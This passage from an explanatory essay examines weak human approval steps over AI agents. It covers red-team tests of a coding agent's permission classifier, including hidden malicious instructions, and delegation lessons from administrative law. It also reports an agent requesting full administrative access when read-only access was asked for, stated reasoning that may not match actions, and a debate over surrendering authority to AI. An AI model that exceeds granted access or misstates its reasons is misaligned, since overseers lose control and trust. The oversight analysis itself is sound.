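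Suppose each of a company's four links starts at 90% and loses two percentage points every quarter. In the first quarter, the share of bad cases that the process stops falls from 66% to 60%. The company would probably miss this change if it tested the process with a few dozen planted cases. Later quarterly drops are no bigger. After two years each link is at 74%, which may still sound respectable, but the process stops only 30% of bad cases.

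An observer who compares each quarter only with the one before may miss a gradual decline. The observer should also compare each result with the first one, using planted cases of the same difficulty, and should record small losses that no score captures, such as a shorter testing period, a reviewer whom nobody replaced, or a new type of release that doesn't need approval. Democratic Erosion (2025), a research group's guide to measuring decline, notes that lists of events like these show well how erosion happens in practice but are hard to turn into scores for comparing countries.

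The observer's standards may drift too. Someone who has watched a company for three years may start to see a two-day review as normal, or may grow harsher after reading about accidents elsewhere. To check, the observer can remove the dates from some old case files, mix them with new ones and have someone score them all. If the old files get lower marks than they first did, the scorers have become stricter. If the old files get the same marks as before and the new ones score worse, the oversight process has probably declined.

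## What to do when an approval step turns out to be ceremonial

A company whose reviewers catch one planted error in ten can repair the approval step, move human judgement to a point where it does more good, or abolish the step and tell everyone who relied on it. The choice depends mostly on why the step fails.

An approval step is worth repairing if it used to work, or if its reviewers do well when they have time. If nobody could check the work in the time available, people should judge something else, such as the agent's plan. And if the operator ignores every objection that would be a serious burden to act on, someone has to give the overseer real power, or the company should stop calling the step a safeguard.

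### Repairing the step

The easiest fix is to ask for fewer approvals. Suppose a developer sees 200 permission prompts a day, spends three seconds on each, and catches 10% of the harmful commands. If software picks out the ten riskiest prompts, the developer can spend a minute on each in the same ten minutes. Even if only half the harmful commands are among those ten, the developer will catch more than before as long as they spot over a fifth of those. The other 190 prompts still need an automated check.

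*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists many other repairs. An agent can finish a unit of work and then show the related changes together, so that a reviewer can see, for example, whether a deletion is safe because the agent made a backup three steps earlier. At risky moments, the software can prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind an approval, or offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. Several people can take shifts on a long task. Reviewers can regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that they still know what good work looks like. They also need evidence that doesn't come only from the agent, so someone should compare its summaries with the raw logs.

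Few of these proposals are backed by evidence from AI agents. Asking doctors to make their own judgment first, one of the most popular recommendations, didn't help in the heart-sound trial. An operator should therefore try a repair on half its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each half catches.

When reviewers recognise a problem but keep quiet, the approval step needs a different fix. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, and that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. A company could also have someone outside the product team decide the pay and next assignment of a reviewer who objects. None of this helps a lone user who approves their own agent's actions, since that user inevitably benefits from the approval.

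The operator should set a deadline for any repair, perhaps three months, because a company can keep promising for years to fix a ceremonial step. If the catch rate hasn't risen by then, the operator should choose another response.

### The case for automated checks

Software doesn't get tired, and its makers can correct it faster than any training course could improve thousands of tired users. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find out what the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would miss. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original missed and missed about 2% of those the original caught.

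Results from ordinary use also favour the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Auto mode did better at every level of severity.

The alternative to auto mode may be no permission checks at all, rather than careful human review. Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of prompts, were starting to turn the checks off entirely.

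*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from across a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 with enough activity to analyse, output per active developer rose 2.09-fold from its level in early 2025. The study's main estimate of the increase due to each developer's own use of AI is 1.46-fold.

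Human review didn't keep up with the 3.1-fold growth in the company's pull requests. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number with no human review must have grown about ninefold. Meanwhile, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, we might have expected more reversals. Either much of the old review was already ceremonial, or the automated reviewers caught similar faults.

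### What the figures leave out

Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined, or what share of each kind its systems had flagged. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, Anthropic's findings would amount to harm in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate, the reverse of the published result. But auto-mode sessions probably run longer and include more actions, so auto mode's advantage could be larger per action than in the published figures.

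Another weakness is that a model did the grading. If the grader and the classifier overlook the same kinds of harm, auto mode will look safer than it is, because the grader will tend to miss the harms that get past the classifier. People should grade a random sample from both groups without knowing which mode each session used.

It can also be hard to tell how much protection the checker adds. Anthropic commissioned a test that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves.

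In the study of pull requests, reversals count only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones from AI-written code. Reversals per developer grew 1.4-fold, though their share of pull requests didn't grow. Humans still reviewed two-thirds of the pull requests, so the study didn't test what happens without human review.

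An automated checker with a blind spot may also allow the same dangerous command for every customer, whereas a tired reviewer who misses it lets one through, so someone must be able to overrule the checker. Claude Code users can already run a blocked action by leaving auto mode, but wrongly allowed actions are harder to overrule because users usually aren't told about them. An operator needs someone who reads a sample of the allowed actions and can tighten the rules or suspend the checker the same day, without asking the team whose work would slow down.

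With those protections, the case for automated checks is good for frequent, routine actions that people can reverse. It is weaker for rare and irreversible actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Moving human judgement to where it works

People can often judge the purpose and limits of a task better than its individual steps. One Anthropic employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch, enforcing the limit the employee had set in the original request.

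An operator can use the same division of labour more widely. Its managers might take an afternoon to decide that no agent may delete customer records or spend more than $500, and software can then apply those limits thousands of times a day. When a person approves an agent's plan, software can check that the agent's actions stay within it, so the approval covers what the agent does as well as what it proposed.

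Reviewing a sample of allowed actions afterwards suits faults that recur and that people can still undo. If one in 200 of the actions a checker allows is a mistake, a random sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the mistakes they see, the chance of finding one falls to 59%. A sample this small would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions. Reviewers who find a data leak a week later also can't retrieve the leaked data.

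The operator should sample more heavily where people review least. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that in open-source AI projects, the human review rate stayed at around 80% for changes with no sign of AI but fell below 30% for accounts classed as "fleet operators". He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to track the code that humans no longer read.

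### What people may delegate, and on what terms

Governments have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than their overseers do. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws lessons from American administrative law, which governs federal agencies. Congress gives an agency power because the agency has expertise that Congress lacks. That same lack of expertise makes it hard for Congress and the courts to tell when the agency makes a bad decision or pursues its own aims.

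The first legal safeguard is a limit on what Congress can delegate to an agency. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to decide a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep control of critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, either by designing the rules themselves or by closely instructing the AI that designs them.

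Procedure is a second protection. A judge who can't tell whether an agency set the right limit for a chemical can still check whether it considered the evidence, heard from the people affected, and gave its true reasons instead of inventing a justification afterwards.

In 2024 the Supreme Court also stopped judges from deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them. The same rule for AI would mean that a system shouldn't decide how far its own authority extends. If a user tells an agent to "clean up the server", the agent shouldn't decide whether that includes the backups.

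In one of Caputo's examples, an AI could divide a company's red team, the people who attack a model to find its faults, among many possible dangers and explain its choices, with a person signing off only on very large shifts. That person would face a few important questions instead of hundreds of small ones. In another example, an AI does the research and proposes the level of capability that should trigger a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person accepts or rejects it. If that person can't follow the analysis, their approval could also become ceremonial. It would be safer for them to decide how much risk is acceptable before seeing the AI's proposal.

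The comparison with administrative law is weakest when it comes to the reasons given for a decision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite evidence that an AI's stated reasoning may not be what drove its actions. Caputo is more hopeful and argues that techniques for examining a model's internal workings could eventually reveal more about its reasons than courts can learn about an official's. Until those techniques can do that, an operator should check an AI's explanation against the logs. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law is a poor fit for many problems in AI governance.

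### The dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much people should eventually delegate to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic employees commonly think people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees believed that people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Their argument applies the case for automated checks on a larger scale. In their view, if AI has proved better than people at finding cures or averting catastrophes, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to insist on keeping those decisions for themselves.

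The report also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He added that companies may need to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI systems. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its original report.

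Sam Altman of OpenAI used the same words as Amodei at a conference that month, calling a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). In September he had told the UN Security Council that increasingly autonomous systems could make decisions that people no longer understand or control.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, also rejected a "handover" of society to AI and said the technology should give everyone greater agency. But he doubted that people could keep control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of AI a thousand times more capable than they are in every field (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). If he is right, an approval step over such a system would be ceremonial from the start, and people would have to exercise control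 earlier, when they decide what to build.

All three executives therefore reject letting AI govern society, while their companies sell products that do more and more without human approval. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei's complaint that some rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". A critic could make the same complaint about Anthropic, whose coding agent now asks for fewer approvals, although the company published its evidence for the change. Any of these companies could support its position by listing the decisions that need a person's consent and reporting how often its reviewers catch planted errors.

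Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but many small tasks can add up to governing. Software that checks one benefit claim is completing a task, but software that checks every claim in a country largely determines who receives benefits. The government may never have decided to give it that role. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence in much this way. A ministry should base its limits on delegation on the combined effect of the decisions, not the importance of each one.

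### Abolishing the step

A ceremonial approval step can harm the approver. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest person.

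In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators put the immediate blame on the driver, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching automation. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The role wasn't purely ceremonial, because the driver had a real duty and a working brake. A reviewer who has to approve 2,000 requests a day has a much better excuse for missing a harmful one, but the log will still name them as the person who approved it.

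Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe another possible harm, which arises because developers often train AI systems on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later users even less careful. They don't show that this has happened, but the risk is a reason to keep habitual approvals out of training data.

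Abolishing the step openly means telling reviewers, customers and regulators that no person checks these decisions, and removing any claim to the contrary from contracts and advertisements. An executive should answer for the choice to run the system this way, and people harmed by a decision still need someone to complain to.

The operator also has to recalculate the risk. Suppose it believed that automated checks stopped half of all bad actions and that reviewers stopped 30% of the rest, so that 35% got through. If the reviewers stopped none, the true figure was always 50%. The operator may decide that 50% is too high and stop using the system for that purpose. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, it may have to stop, because admitting that there is none doesn't make the automated decision lawful.

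An operator that never wanted oversight will be glad to abolish the approval step. Its board or regulator should therefore decide whether to abolish it, after seeing evidence that repair failed or was never feasible.

### Whether to keep a weak step in reserve

One reason to keep a ceremonial step is that someone may later revive it. For four decades Poland's parliament, the Sejm, approved what the Communist party wanted, and two small parties held seats as the Communists' loyal partners. In June 1989 a partly free election let the opposition compete for 35% of the seats, and the Solidarity movement won all of them. The Communists and their partners still had a majority, but that summer the two small parties changed sides. In August the Sejm voted 378 to 4 to make Solidarity's Tadeusz Mazowiecki prime minister, the first non-Communist to lead a government in the Soviet bloc since the 1940s.

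The Sejm didn't bring this about alone. Strikes and an economic crisis had weakened the Communists, and Moscow was no longer willing to keep them in power by force. Still, when the balance of power changed, the deputies already had seats, a voting procedure and the legal authority to choose a government.

A release committee that has approved everything for years might similarly start refusing after an accident or a change of chief executive, if it still has the right to refuse. Unlike a deputy voting against a government, though, a reviewer needs technical training, and one who hasn't examined an agent's logs for four years may not know what to look for.

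The argument against waiting is that the step may never become effective again, and people rely on it in the meantime. If engineers expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes, they may test their own work less. Suppose this raises the share of faulty changes from 2% to 3%, and the reviewer catches one fault in ten. Then 2.7% of changes go through with a fault, compared with 2% if there were no reviewer and the engineers knew it.

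The company can end the routine signature but keep the overseer's right to open any case, see the evidence and stop the action. Nobody would then mistake a signature for a check, and the overseer would still have authority if circumstances changed. But an unused right can become ceremonial too, so the company should test it at least once a year by having the overseer examine and halt a randomly chosen case. If the overseer can no longer follow the evidence, or the work continues despite the halt, there is little real oversight left to revive.
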